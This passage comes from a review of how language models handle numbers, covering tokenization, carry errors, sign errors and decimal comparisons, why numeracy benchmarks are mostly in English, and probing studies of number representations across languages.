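DeBERTa-v3 had hardly learned the arithmetic task, since always answering "follows" would be right 42% of the time. The larger models were better at arithmetic but had no clear advantage on the other tasks, and neither did models specially trained for mathematics. Most models rarely recognized when the text doesn't settle the question, and two of the mathematical models never did in the "more than" and "less than" task.

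Some of these labels are debatable. Mahendra and colleagues count "Charles traveled for 2 hours" as contradicting "Charles traveled for three hours", but a reader could reasonably argue that anyone who travelled for three hours also travelled for two.

Search engines often use text-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector so that a query can be matched with similar passages. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* tested whether 13 of these models tell numbers apart in context. For example, the vector for "Who owns over 15% of the company?" should be closer to the vector for "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" than to the vector for the same sentence with 5%. The models' average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on numbers such as 0.8, with 62%, and no better than guessing on four-digit whole numbers.

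They were also much better at questions with "above" than with "below". A model that placed larger numbers closer to every question would show the same pattern and would score 50% overall.

The paper also reports linear regressions trained to recover the numbers from the vectors, and concludes from their adjusted *R*² scores that probes are a poor guide to this task. All the scores were above 1, which is impossible for a valid fit. The formula gives such values when a regression has more weights than cases, and a higher value then means a worse fit, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

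### GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3

In 2026, Ni tested newer models on Yang and colleagues' questions, Li and colleagues' questions, and GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems with the numbers changed. GSM-Symbolic also has a harder version with an extra clause in each problem. Ni tested Gemini 3 at two settings, one with minimal reasoning before the answer and one with a lot.

| Exact match or accuracy | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3, minimal | Gemini 3, high |
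|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number Cookbook, familiar lengths | 76.6% | 82.2% | 92.5% | 86.4% |
| Number Cookbook, longer numbers | 40.2% | 50.0% | 63.4% | 85.0% |
| NumericBench, arithmetic | 84.2% | 71.0% | 77.0% | 77.2% |
| NumericBench, lists of numbers | 98.3% | 33.9% | 66.3% | 69.2% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 96.8% | 75.7% | 26.4% | 78.2% |
| GSM-Symbolic, extra clause | 94.3% | 85.5% | 10.5% | 56.3% |

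Long reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on longer numbers by more than 20 points. Most of the gain came from calculation, which improved by 28.7 points, while tasks such as comparing and converting numbers improved by 9.3. This is what one would expect, since reasoning lets a model write down carries and intermediate results. With long reasoning, Gemini used 6,247 tokens per question instead of 293, about 21 times as many. On numbers of familiar length, the extra reasoning lowered the score by 6 points.

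The "minimal" setting may not have tested direct answers. Gemini's visible replies averaged 169 tokens at that setting, far more than it takes to write a number, so Gemini was probably writing out some of its working. At the high setting, its visible replies averaged 38 tokens.

GPT-5.4 came last on the Number Cookbook tasks and first on the other two sets. Ni concludes that skill with isolated numbers only partly carries over to numbers in context. The word problems support this, but the NumericBench arithmetic questions don't, because in Li and colleagues' original they give two numbers and an operation without any context. The ranking also depends on the marking rule. On longer numbers, Claude beat GPT-5.4 by 10 points on exact match but scored lower on digit match, with 62.0% against 65.2%.

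The survey contains some errors. It counts 44 combinations of task and notation where Yang and colleagues have 41, and it gets the names of both benchmarks' authors wrong. Another of its tables puts the cost of reasoning at about 18 times instead of 21. The survey also doesn't define which lengths are familiar. Some scores are hard to believe. Claude did better on the harder word problems than on the easier ones, and Gemini's 26.4% on school problems seems more likely to come from a fault in the prompt or the marking than from a lack of ability. Ni doesn't explain either result.

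The decline with length is well supported, since Bie and colleagues found it in each of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking of the three companies' models is much less certain.

### Letting the model use a calculator

Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run code. With code, it was the only model whose accuracy did not fall substantially as the numbers grew, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. Its few errors occurred when it didn't run code or miscopied the result.

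Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) point out in *Close enough?* that commercial models now often use tools for large calculations. The failures on 50-digit additions therefore matter little to someone who wants a sum done, if the model has a tool and uses it. But a tool can't help a model that picks the wrong figure from a table or mistakes milligrams for grams. Ni recommends tools for finance, engineering and medicine, but notes that the model still has to extract the right numbers and set up the right calculation.

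Tests without tools are still useful for finding out what a model can do by itself, and for cases where it answers without calling a tool. According to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), research on tool use is increasingly displacing research on unaided arithmetic.

### Numerals that do not line up

Commas helped GPT-3.5 because they made its tokenizer group digits in threes from the right instead of the left. Singh and Strouse give this sum as an example:

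| | Tokens without commas | Tokens with commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · , · 302 · , · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · , · 529 · , · 456 |
| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · , · 831 · , · 536 |

Without commas, the first tokens of the numbers being added, 830 and 352, stand for ten-thousands, but the first token of the sum, 118, stands for hundred-thousands, because the sum has one more digit. Adding 830 and 352 gives 1182, or 1183 with the carry, which doesn't fit in one token, so the first three digits go into the first output token and the fourth into the next. When the sum was longer than both numbers, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time without commas. Its wrong answers almost always had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. When the sum was as long as one of the numbers, it did about as well without commas as with them.

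Singh and Strouse ruled out two other explanations for the benefit of commas. Separators such as "#" worked about as well, so the reason was not just that the model was more used to seeing commas. Separators that kept the grouping from the left did not help, so the extra tokens alone were not the reason. When the examples in the prompt showed the model how to repeat the numbers with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the commas were there from the start.

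Newer models still show this effect to some degree. GPT-5 also groups digits in threes, and Bie and colleagues found it significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group. Most of its errors were misalignments, in which it added the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, a shift of one place gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, the length of a token in GPT-4o, while the Gemini models most often shifted it by one.

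Yang and colleagues trained small models from scratch with one, two or three digits per token, grouped from the right. One digit per token worked best for adding whole numbers and decimals and for multiplying, including on numbers longer than those in training. Changing the tokenizer of an already trained model made the model worse.

### Carries in long numbers

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes in the same experiment were carrying errors. People add from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. A language model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to account for any carry from the right before it writes the digits there.

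The difficult columns are those that add up to 9 or 10, where a small slip changes whether there is a carry. Bie and colleagues call a mistake there a close carry error. They found that these errors mostly behaved like independent accidents. If a model goes wrong on each such column with probability *p*, it gets a sum with *n* of them right with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

About 19% of the columns in a random sum add up to 9 or 10, counting any carry they receive. If a model had a 2% chance of getting each of these columns wrong and made no other errors, it would get about 93% of 20-digit sums right and 68% of 100-digit sums. Accuracy can therefore fall with length even if the model adds columns as well in long sums as in short ones.

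*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) looked for the cause in Gemma and Mistral models that use one digit per token. When a model was writing the hundreds digit of a sum, probes could read that digit well from its hidden state, the tens digit less well, and the units digit with less than 24% accuracy. The paper's hypothesis is that these models look only one digit ahead. That would be enough for 461 + 375, where the tens add up to 13, but not for 458 + 345, where the tens add up to 9 and the model needs the units to determine that the hundreds digit is 8 and not 7.

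Bolton and colleagues gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, against 44.4% for a random wrong digit. One would expect this if the model tracked whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than the digit itself, which wave representations of numbers would allow. But they did not examine the models' internal representations. The pattern was weaker in the two other Qwen models and missing in Llama and Gemma, which also got far fewer answers right.

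Counting produces similar mistakes in newer models. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash sometimes miscounted a long list by exactly a hundred, and a Gemma 4 model's most common wrong answer was ten too low. Writing the count in words instead of digits did not consistently change how far the models could count.

### 9.11 and 9.9

The usual explanation for why models rank 9.11 above 9.9 is tokenization. Ni argues that a model receives 9.11 as the tokens "9", "." and "11", and ranks it higher because 11 is larger than the 9 after the decimal point in 9.9.

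Grouping several digits into one token can't be the whole explanation for errors in comparing decimals. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) shows Qwen2.5-7B answering that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The model wrote that the whole-number parts were equal, and then that .11 must be greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. But Qwen2.5 uses one digit per token, according to *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), so it never received 11 as a single token. It treated the digits after the point as a whole number, as schoolchildren sometimes do, and writing out its reasoning showed the mistake but did not correct it.

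Training text may encourage models to treat 9.11 as larger than 9.9, because 9.11 does come after 9.9 in software versions and chapter numbers. The wording of the question may also matter. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) examines the hypothesis that the error in Llama 3.1 8B depends on the format, comparing "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" with the same question after a "Q:". A fair test of decimals should therefore use more than one wording and many pairs of numbers, some with the same number of decimal places and some with different numbers of places.

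### The lost minus sign

Jobanputra and colleagues gave eight pretrained models additions and subtractions with numbers small enough to be single tokens. Pretrained models have learned to continue text but have had no further training to follow instructions. Most of the eight got nearly all the additions right, and nearly all the subtractions with a positive answer. When the answer was negative, most failed almost completely. The table shows how four of the models did on the subtractions with negative answers. "Sign ignored" counts 4 as a correct answer to 3 − 7.

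| Model | Pretrained | Pretrained, sign ignored | Sign ignored, after five examples | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3% | 24.9% | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4% | 36.9% | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.2% | 49.1% | 90.7% | 99.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 13.7% | 96.6% | 94.5% | 88.3% |

OLMo-2-32B nearly always gave the right absolute value but left out the minus sign. The other models often got the absolute value wrong too, until the prompt included five worked examples. The examples did little to help with the sign, and with them Gemma-2-9B's score fell to zero when the sign was required. Writing the problems as −7 + 3 instead of 3 − 7 gave the same results, so the models had trouble with producing negative answers rather than with subtraction. Probes could predict almost perfectly from the hidden states whether the answer should be negative, which is another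 case of a model's answers not reflecting what its hidden states contain.

Instruction-tuned versions of all eight models scored between 88% and 100%. Jobanputra and colleagues suspect this is because the models' further training included subtractions with negative answers, as the published training data for OLMo-2 did. The instruction-tuned models also had more room to work the problem out before answering, because they could use up to 500 tokens for a reply and the pretrained models only 20. Ni lists dropping the minus sign among the failures of current models, but in these results it mainly affects pretrained models, which few people use directly.

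## Why most numeracy tests are in English

Nearly all the experiments described so far used English wherever they used words. Wallace and colleagues studied English in 2019. Levy and Geva gave their probes bare numerals but asked their comparison questions in English, as Yuchi and colleagues did later. Štefánik and colleagues, who probed numbers inside ordinary sentences, list their models' focus on English as a limitation. The main early exception is the 2020 study by Johnson and colleagues, who probed for number words in four languages and knew of few earlier studies like it.

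Most tests that put questions to models are also in English. Ni describes current benchmarks as "almost entirely English and decimal" and calls numeracy across languages understudied. The main exception in the survey is MGSM (2022), a translation of 250 school word problems from the English set GSM8K. *Multi-LMentry* (Moroni, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds an English set of very easy questions in eight more languages. In two of its 25 tasks, the model picks the larger or smaller of two numbers. *MultiNRC* (Fabbri, Mares and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,055 reasoning questions, 261 of them in mathematics, collected from native speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese.

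| Test | Year | Languages | How the numbers appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | 2019 | English | Digits and number words |
| Johnson and colleagues | 2020 | English, Danish, French, Japanese | Number words |
| MGSM | 2022 | English and ten others | Digits in word problems |
| Levy and Geva | 2024 | English | Digits, with number words in an appendix |
| Štefánik and colleagues | 2025 | English | Digits in sentences, and "one" to "ten" |
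| Moroni and colleagues | 2025 | English, Basque, Brazilian Portuguese, Catalan, Galician, German, Italian, Korean, Spanish | Pairs of numbers to compare |
| Fabbri and colleagues | 2025 | French, Spanish, Chinese, with English versions | Problems about local money, calendars and counting |
| Reddy and colleagues | 2026 | English, and one language for each of 20 other scripts | Sums in 21 numeral scripts |
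| Yuchi and colleagues | 2026 | English | Digits and scientific notation |

### How much research covers only English

*Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) sorted 7,906 papers by the languages they studied. The papers came from the main 2023 to 2025 conferences in natural language processing, the field that builds and tests language technology. English was the only language in 6,152 of them (78%). Another 350 (4%) studied a single language other than English, which was Chinese in about half the cases, and 903 (11%) named several languages. The rest mentioned many languages without naming them or involved no human language.

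Barkhordar and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort the papers, and its labels matched human labels on 93 of 100 papers. Papers that named no language but used well-known English benchmarks were counted as English, which seems reasonable because they did study English.

Counts of benchmarks are harder to interpret, because many benchmarks cover English along with other languages. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) found English in 45 of 56 medical benchmarks and Chinese in 17. Those counts add up to 62, so at least six benchmarks include both languages and at most 39 are English-only.

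English is also prominent in collections meant to cover other languages. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) excluded English-only benchmarks, yet English was still the most common language, with nearly 1,000 appearances. *A Survey of Multilingual Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning datasets mostly cover Chinese, English, French and German. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that 36% of the languages appeared in only one.

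None of these counts singles out numeracy. Ni's description suggests that numeracy tests are no more varied than the rest.

### Reasons that researchers give

The reason with the most direct support is the time and money that translation takes. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) notes that many multilingual benchmarks are translations of English ones, and that professional translation takes more time and money than machine translation.

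Writing new questions takes even more work. Fabbri and colleagues had a native speaker write each question and answer in their benchmark. Other native speakers then checked the question, and another group checked that leading models failed on it. Moroni and colleagues had native speakers recreate the questions in each language by hand, because direct translation could introduce errors and ambiguities.

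Marking the answers adds work and expense. Moroni and colleagues wrote about ten text patterns per task for each language to recognise correct replies. The patterns agreed with human markers on 90.8% of replies in English but only 81.4% in Basque, which has a richer system of word endings. Using OpenAI's o1-mini to mark the replies of ten models would have cost about $5,000.

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* estimates that the benchmarks it collected cost more than $11 million in total. The estimate is based on an assumed ten cents per example, which is very little to pay for a question that one native speaker writes and others check.

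Researchers without such budgets rely on volunteers. Johnson et al. had volunteers check eleven sentence templates. Reddy et al. had friends and colleagues judge translations, along with Google Translate and two language models. They accepted a translation if two of the four kinds of judge approved it, so an item could pass without a native speaker's approval.

The models' training text may also favour English tests. Reddy and colleagues treat Hindu-Arabic digits as the default because English and many other languages use them, and because they make up nearly three quarters of the digits in large collections of training text. They describe the models' training data as centred on English, and Štefánik and colleagues say the same of their models. Neither paper gives this as its reason for testing in English, but it is a plausible one. Probing requires a model with public weights, and if that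 model was trained on little Hindi, a low score in Hindi may reflect weak Hindi more than weak numeracy.

### Reasons that have to be inferred

Researchers may believe that digits are the same everywhere. Levy and Geva's main experiment gave the model only a numeral, such as 375, so there seemed to be no language to choose. But the model had learned what 375 means mostly from English text, and the digits in 375 belong to one script among many.

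Johnson and colleagues chose number words instead of digits, partly because number words have a grammar that a model can get wrong. "Two hundred three and fifty" isn't valid English, whereas almost any string of digits is a valid numeral. The researchers also worried that a model given both forms could score well just by learning which word goes with which numeral.

Another likely reason is that much ready-made material is in English. The DROP questions that Wallace and colleagues altered come partly from reports of American football games, GSM8K consists of English school problems, and NumerSense consists of English commonsense sentences about numbers. Researchers can turn these into an English test with very little work. Fabbri and colleagues point out that most multilingual reasoning benchmarks are translations of English ones, so even tests in other languages often keep English subject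 matter.

One of their own French questions is about buying a house *en viager*, which means paying a lump sum and then a monthly amount for as long as the seller lives. Finding the seller's age requires knowing the year of the sixth Cannes film festival. Translating an American school problem would not have produced this question.

Researchers' habit of comparing new results with earlier English ones is probably another reason, since a new probe's score is easier to interpret next to an older probe's score on the same numerals. The evidence for this habit in language research is indirect and comes from reviews that Barkhordar and colleagues collected. In about 10.5% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, the reviewer unfairly marked the paper down for its choice of language, compared with 0.4% of reviews of papers on English. One reviewer wanted a method that had been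 tested on three Chinese dialogue datasets to be tested on English as well.

Such explicit demands for English were rare. In the 73 unfair comments that Barkhordar and colleagues read closely, reviewers named English as the missing standard in only 9% and asked for more languages in general in 62%. But reviewers almost never made these complaints about papers that covered only English. Researchers who want to publish a numeracy test therefore have some reason to choose English, although no study has surveyed them about whether this influenced their choice.

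### The argument that English tests are enough

The sum 47 + 36 is 83 in every language. A model that can add in English should not need to learn addition again in French, so if it fails in French, the problem must be in reading the question or writing the answer. On this view, researchers should test reading and writing separately and keep the numeracy tests in English, where questions are easy to write and check. Users who write in other languages also mostly use the same ten digits.

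Levy and Geva trained their digit probes only on numerals, but the probes also worked to some extent on number words. This suggests that the model represents "forty-seven" and "47" similarly, and it could in principle do the same for *quarante-sept*.

Johnson and colleagues expected the probes to do best in Japanese, which has regular number words, and worst in French. The results didn't follow that order, and the ranking of the languages changed from task to task. The models differed more consistently than the languages did, so the researchers concluded that the structure of the languages probably mattered little. The evidence for this is weak on the task of comparing sizes, because the probes mostly did badly at it in all four languages, and low scores make a real difference between languages hard to detect.

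The strongest evidence comes from Li and Sproat (2026), who tested in *Last Words* whether a model could learn a number system that it had certainly never seen. They invented six languages with different rules for number words. In the simplest, words for 1 to 9, 10, 100 and 1,000 combine by multiplication and addition. Others put the unit before the ten, as German does, or put the multiplier after "thousand", so that 2,000 is "thousand two", as in Igbo, a language of Nigeria. For each language, the model received about 45 examples, mainly the numbers from 1 to 30 and a few larger ones. It then had to write out 500 other numbers below a million in words.

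Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, got almost none of the numbers right when it had to write a program to do the conversion, and it did very badly in three of the six languages when it worked by reasoning alone. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, made no errors in four of the languages.

Opus 4.8's apparent errors in the other two came from a mistake in the test. Li and Sproat meant "one" to be the only multiplier that comes before "thousand", but their program also put 12, 163 and every other multiplier starting with the digit 1 there. They also accidentally left out some of the examples that might have revealed this rule. Opus 4.8 had followed the rule they intended, so they counted its performance as perfect.

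A model that can learn an invented number system from 45 examples seems unlikely to need a separate numeracy test for every real language. But all six languages in the experiment count in tens, so it doesn't cover systems like the French and Danish ones. The experiment also tested only whether models could convert digits into words, and a model might do that perfectly and still make mistakes when adding two number words.

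### The argument that they are not

An English test with Hindu-Arabic digits uses only one set of number words, one script and one format, so it can't detect problems with others. A model that can't read १७२९ or the Danish word for ninety can still get full marks.

This also applies to some multilingual tests. Ni describes MGSM as containing digits in other scripts, but Reddy and colleagues report that it keeps Hindu-Arabic digits in every language. Reddy and colleagues are more likely to be right, because they studied scripts closely and Ni's survey gets details of other benchmarks wrong. Ni also reports that the gap between English and other languages is larger on MGSM than on benchmarks without numbers, and attributes this to differences in how languages write numbers. If the digits are the same in every language, their script can't explain the gap. Translation errors account for part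 of it.

Reddy and colleagues found that changing the script of a sum made models less accurate, and that prompts listing which digit corresponds to which recovered much of the loss. The models could often do the arithmetic once they could read the numbers. A defender of English tests can cite this as evidence that calculation was not the problem. But numeracy includes reading numbers, and a model that misreads a sum typed in Bengali digits gives the user a wrong answer even if it can do the arithmetic.

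Number words differ between languages even more than digits do. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 29, which is 20 + 9 in French, 30 − 1 in Bengali and 2 × 12 + 5 in Birom, a language of Nigeria. The words leave out the plus, minus and multiplication signs, so the listener has to supply them.

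To test whether models could do this, the researchers took ten puzzles about number systems, each from a different language, from linguistics competitions for secondary-school students. They replaced the number words with invented symbols and words so that a model could not rely on remembering the language. OpenAI's o1-mini often failed these puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them once the arithmetic signs were written in. Even GPT-4 succeeded on very simple puzzles that varied one feature at a time, such as the base or the order of the parts. The models seemed to have difficulty working out how several parts combine.

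Telling o1-mini which language a puzzle came from also helped, even though the words were invented. It helped more than a general explanation that number words contain hidden additions and multiplications. The model was probably relying on training data about that language, so this would not help with a language that has little written about it.

These results come from ten puzzles and an older model, and Opus 4.8 has since learned invented number systems that Sonnet 4.5 could not. But Li and Sproat provided every number from 1 to 30 with its value, while a competition puzzle gives only a few clues, so these two studies don't show whether Opus 4.8 would solve the puzzles.

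Even a model that reads every digit correctly could have trouble with large numbers. Štefánik and colleagues note that Chinese and Japanese often group numbers by ten thousands. In Japanese, 123,456,789 can be written as 1億2345万6789, which is one hundred-million, 2,345 ten-thousands and 6,789. A tokenizer that cuts the plain numeral into 123, 456 and 789 splits it where "million" and "thousand" go in English, but the Japanese units go elsewhere. A test in English can't measure whether this mismatch causes errors.

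Moroni and colleagues report that their nine-language test revealed failures that did not show up in single-language tests. Only two of the 25 tasks behind that result are about numbers, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters. Fabbri and colleagues had native speakers translate mathematics questions into English, and models scored on average about 10 percentage points higher on the English versions.

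Part of that gap may come from how Fabbri and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a question only if at least three of five leading models got it wrong in the original language. Some of those failures were bound to be chance, so the same models would do somewhat better on any new version, including an English one. But the questions about culture and traditions were chosen the same way and showed no large gap, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Fabbri and colleagues think the models were better at recalling the local facts in English. If so, the gap reflects knowledge of things like *viager* sales more than skill with numbers.

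### What would settle the question

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. A better test would put the same sum to the same model in versions that differ in one respect at a time. For Hindi, the sum 47 + 36 needs at least five versions:

| Wording of the question | How 47 appears | What a lower score than in the first row would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 47 | |
| Hindi | 47 | Trouble with the Hindi wording |
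| English | ४७ | Trouble with Devanagari digits |
| Hindi | ४७ | Trouble with the wording, the digits or both |
| Hindi | सैंतालीस | Trouble with the wording or the number words |

The fourth version is necessary because the effects may not be additive. Reddy and colleagues found that models did better when the words in the question were in a language that uses the same script as the digits. A model could therefore do worse on the third version than on the fourth, even though the fourth contains less English.

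The test also needs questions without numbers in each language, to measure how well the model handles the language in general. Multi-LMentry already has such questions, for example which of two words has more letters. A model's errors with numbers in Basque show a problem with numeracy if it does worse on the number tasks than its other Basque scores would predict, but not if it is equally weak on every task.

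English tests would be enough if a model's English numeracy score, together with its general ability in another language, reliably predicted its numeracy score in that language. This would have to hold for number words and other scripts as well as Hindu-Arabic digits, and for languages with little training text. A few clear failures would show that researchers need to test those languages directly.

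The number of questions also matters. A model that makes no errors on 500 numbers could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. That rate would have little effect on a benchmark score but would be a serious problem in a program that reads prices or drug doses aloud. Li and Sproat note that such mistakes are hard to predict. For example, a model may read 1,234,567 correctly except for the last two digits, which it reads as "seventy six".

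Whether English tests are enough may also depend on the model. The best evidence that number skills transfer comes from Opus 4.8, a commercial model that outsiders cannot probe. Most probing studies use open models with around eight billion parameters or fewer, and Reddy and colleagues found that small models could rarely even convert digits from most other scripts. English tests could be enough for the strongest models but miss failures in the smaller ones that researchers can probe.

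## Probing for numbers inside a model across languages

Johnson and colleagues' 2020 study covered English, Danish, French and Japanese. They used three models that learn by filling in hidden words: multilingual BERT, a compressed copy of it called DistilBERT, and XLM. They used a program to spell out the numbers from 0 to 999 in each language, then froze each model and trained a probe with one hidden layer on its vectors.

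### Valid number words and larger numbers

In the first task, the probe had to distinguish valid number words from invalid ones, which the researchers made by joining two numbers or putting one inside the other, as in "fifty-five two hundred" and "two fifty-five hundred". In the second task, the probe had to identify which of two number words stood for the larger number. Each task had one version with number words alone and another with sentences such as "There are seven hundred books in the library". The sentences came from eleven templates, and both sentences in a pair used the same one. Every version had 30,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test examples.

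The probes recognized valid number words better than chance in all four languages, and DistilBERT's sometimes made no errors. But the probes were mostly poor at picking the larger number. On both tasks, they did at least as well on number words alone as on full sentences. Johnson and colleagues had expected sentences to be easier because sentences look more like the models' training text. They suspect the other words made the number harder to find.

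As a check, they trained the models themselves on the tasks. After 20 passes through the data, all three scored above 99% everywhere except on Danish sentences, where they reached 95%. Faulty data therefore can't explain the probes' low scores.

The good result on the first task is less convincing than it looks because there are only 1,000 valid number words up to 999. A set of 50,000 bare examples must therefore either repeat those words many times, which lets the probe memorize them, or consist almost entirely of invalid strings, in which case a probe that always answers "invalid" would be right about 98% of the time.

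The poor result on the second task is more convincing because the same overlap should have helped the probes. Nearly every number in the test pairs must also have appeared in the training pairs, so a probe could have learned the value of each number word separately.

### Does model size explain the results?

The languages did not rank in the order that Johnson and colleagues had predicted, but the prediction was doubtful from the start. It ranked French last because French counts partly in twenties, yet it ranked Danish level with English. Danish counts in twenties from 50 to 99, and French only from 70 to 99, so by that reasoning the prediction should have put Danish last.

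BERT was clearly the worst of the models, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points in French. Johnson and colleagues suggested that larger models did better. They listed BERT at 110 million parameters, DistilBERT at 134 million and XLM at about 550 million.

The figure of 110 million parameters for BERT is wrong and probably belongs to the English-only BERT. Hugging Face's page for *DistilBERT base multilingual model (cased)* gives 177 million for multilingual BERT and 134 million for DistilBERT. DistilBERT was therefore the smallest of the three models, yet it did best in most of the tests on valid number words. XLM, the largest, did best in only some of the comparisons, including those between bare number words in English and Japanese.

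Depth is another possible explanation. DistilBERT has six layers and BERT has twelve, and the software that Johnson and colleagues used normally gives the probe a vector from the last layer. Later studies of other models found numbers harder to recover from the last layer than from the middle layers. Probing BERT's sixth layer would be a simple test of this.

Johnson and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language, so even perfect probes wouldn't have shown whether the model had one representation of 47 or a different one for each of the four languages.

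### What sharing a representation could mean

People may not have a single representation of a number either. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) describes the triple-code model, an influential account in psychology in which the brain handles digits, number words and rough magnitudes separately and converts between them.

*Beyond the Readout* (2026) distinguishes two ways a language model can share number representations. In the first, the model represents 47 along the same directions of the hidden state, however the number reached it. In the second, the numbers have the same arrangement but lie along different directions, like the hours on two clock faces, one turned by 90°. The hours are in the same order on both, but reading the turned clock as if it were upright gives the wrong hour every time.

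The paper tested this on sums and differences that a model computed from text or from images. When the researchers used the directions found for text to intervene on images, or the reverse, they recovered only 53.2% of the full effect. After they rotated and rescaled the directions, they recovered 91.4%. In that model, the results from text and images therefore shared an arrangement but lay along different directions. Numbers in different languages could be related in the same way.

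### Do multilingual models work through English?

Researchers often study a model's internal language with the logit lens. This method takes a hidden state from a middle layer and uses the model's last step to turn it into probabilities for the next token. These are roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese passages. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the logit lens assigned a higher probability to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. Baichuan-2, which learned mostly from Chinese, showed the reverse pattern on English text. BLOOM, whose training text was more balanced, had no clear internal language.

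They also compared sums in digits with the same sums in English words. The hidden states for "5+3" and "five plus three" were similar, which they expected because the embeddings of "5" and "five" are already close. But "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with other values, although "5+3" and "two plus six" share no numbers. When Llama 3 was about to write a numeral, the logit lens gave the digit and the English word similar probabilities until about layer 25, after which the digit became more probable. This suggests that English number words and digits share some representation in the middle layers. The experiment did not include number words in any other language.

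Models differ in how much they use English internally when writing in other languages. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models write non-English sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. It appeared for 71% of the Mandarin words from Gemma-2-27B, but for only 41% of those from Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. English equivalents appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for words such as "the". Steering the models towards a topic worked best with directions computed from English sentences, even when the output was in another language.

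The method of measurement affects such findings. According to *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026), a hidden state can resemble those of one language while the logit lens decodes it into words of another. The logit lens is also less informative for numerals. The token 47, for example, is the same in English and French, so its appearance in a middle layer doesn't show which language the model is using, or whether it is using one at all.

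Shared answers cause a similar problem. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) compared a model's hidden states at the end of its reasoning on problems in other languages with those for the English versions. The similarity to English was greater for languages with a lot of training text than for languages such as Swahili. But the correct answer was the same number in every language, and the paper acknowledges that this alone could have made the hidden states similar.

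### Features that depend on the script

Several studies of whether languages share representations use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a short list of active features, each ideally standing for one thing. Researchers then compare two texts by the Jaccard similarity of their lists, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) used Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The two versions of a sentence shared no tokens, but their feature lists had a similarity of 0.58 across the Gemma 3 models. Unrelated sentences in the two scripts scored 0.28. A paraphrase in the same script scored about 0.54, so changing the script made slightly less difference than changing the wording. The similarity between the two versions of a sentence rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to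 0.65 in the largest. The study used only 30 sentences and their paraphrases.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They searched for neurons and features that respond mainly to one language, then repeated the search after rewriting languages such as Hindi in Latin letters. The sets found before and after rewriting overlapped little, typically with a similarity below 0.3, and the set for Hindi in Latin letters had almost nothing in common with the set for English.

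Both results can be right. Verma and colleagues selected language-specific units, which leaves out any feature that responds to the same meaning in several languages. Karne counted every active feature. A model could represent a sentence's meaning with features shared across languages and its script with separate ones, and a number probe might pick up either kind.

Models also appear to convert between scripts internally. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite Malayalam words in scripts such as Devanagari and Arabic. In the upper layers, the logit lens often showed the word in Latin letters before the model wrote it in the target script. A model might similarly turn ४७ into 47 before using it. The two forms would then share a representation in later layers but not in early ones.

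It is unclear whether larger models share more of their representations across languages. Karne's results suggest that they do, but *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) found that the hidden states of larger models tended to occupy a separate region for each language, while those of smaller models stayed in a common region closest to English. Accuracy fell as the hidden states moved away from the common region.

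### Mathematics in several languages

Number representations might follow the same pattern as mathematical reasoning, which researchers have studied more. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) had five small models solve the MGSM word problems in six languages. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in all six, which left 60 of 250 for Llama. They then measured, for each problem, the share of active features that two languages had in common.

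| Model | Shared features |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% |
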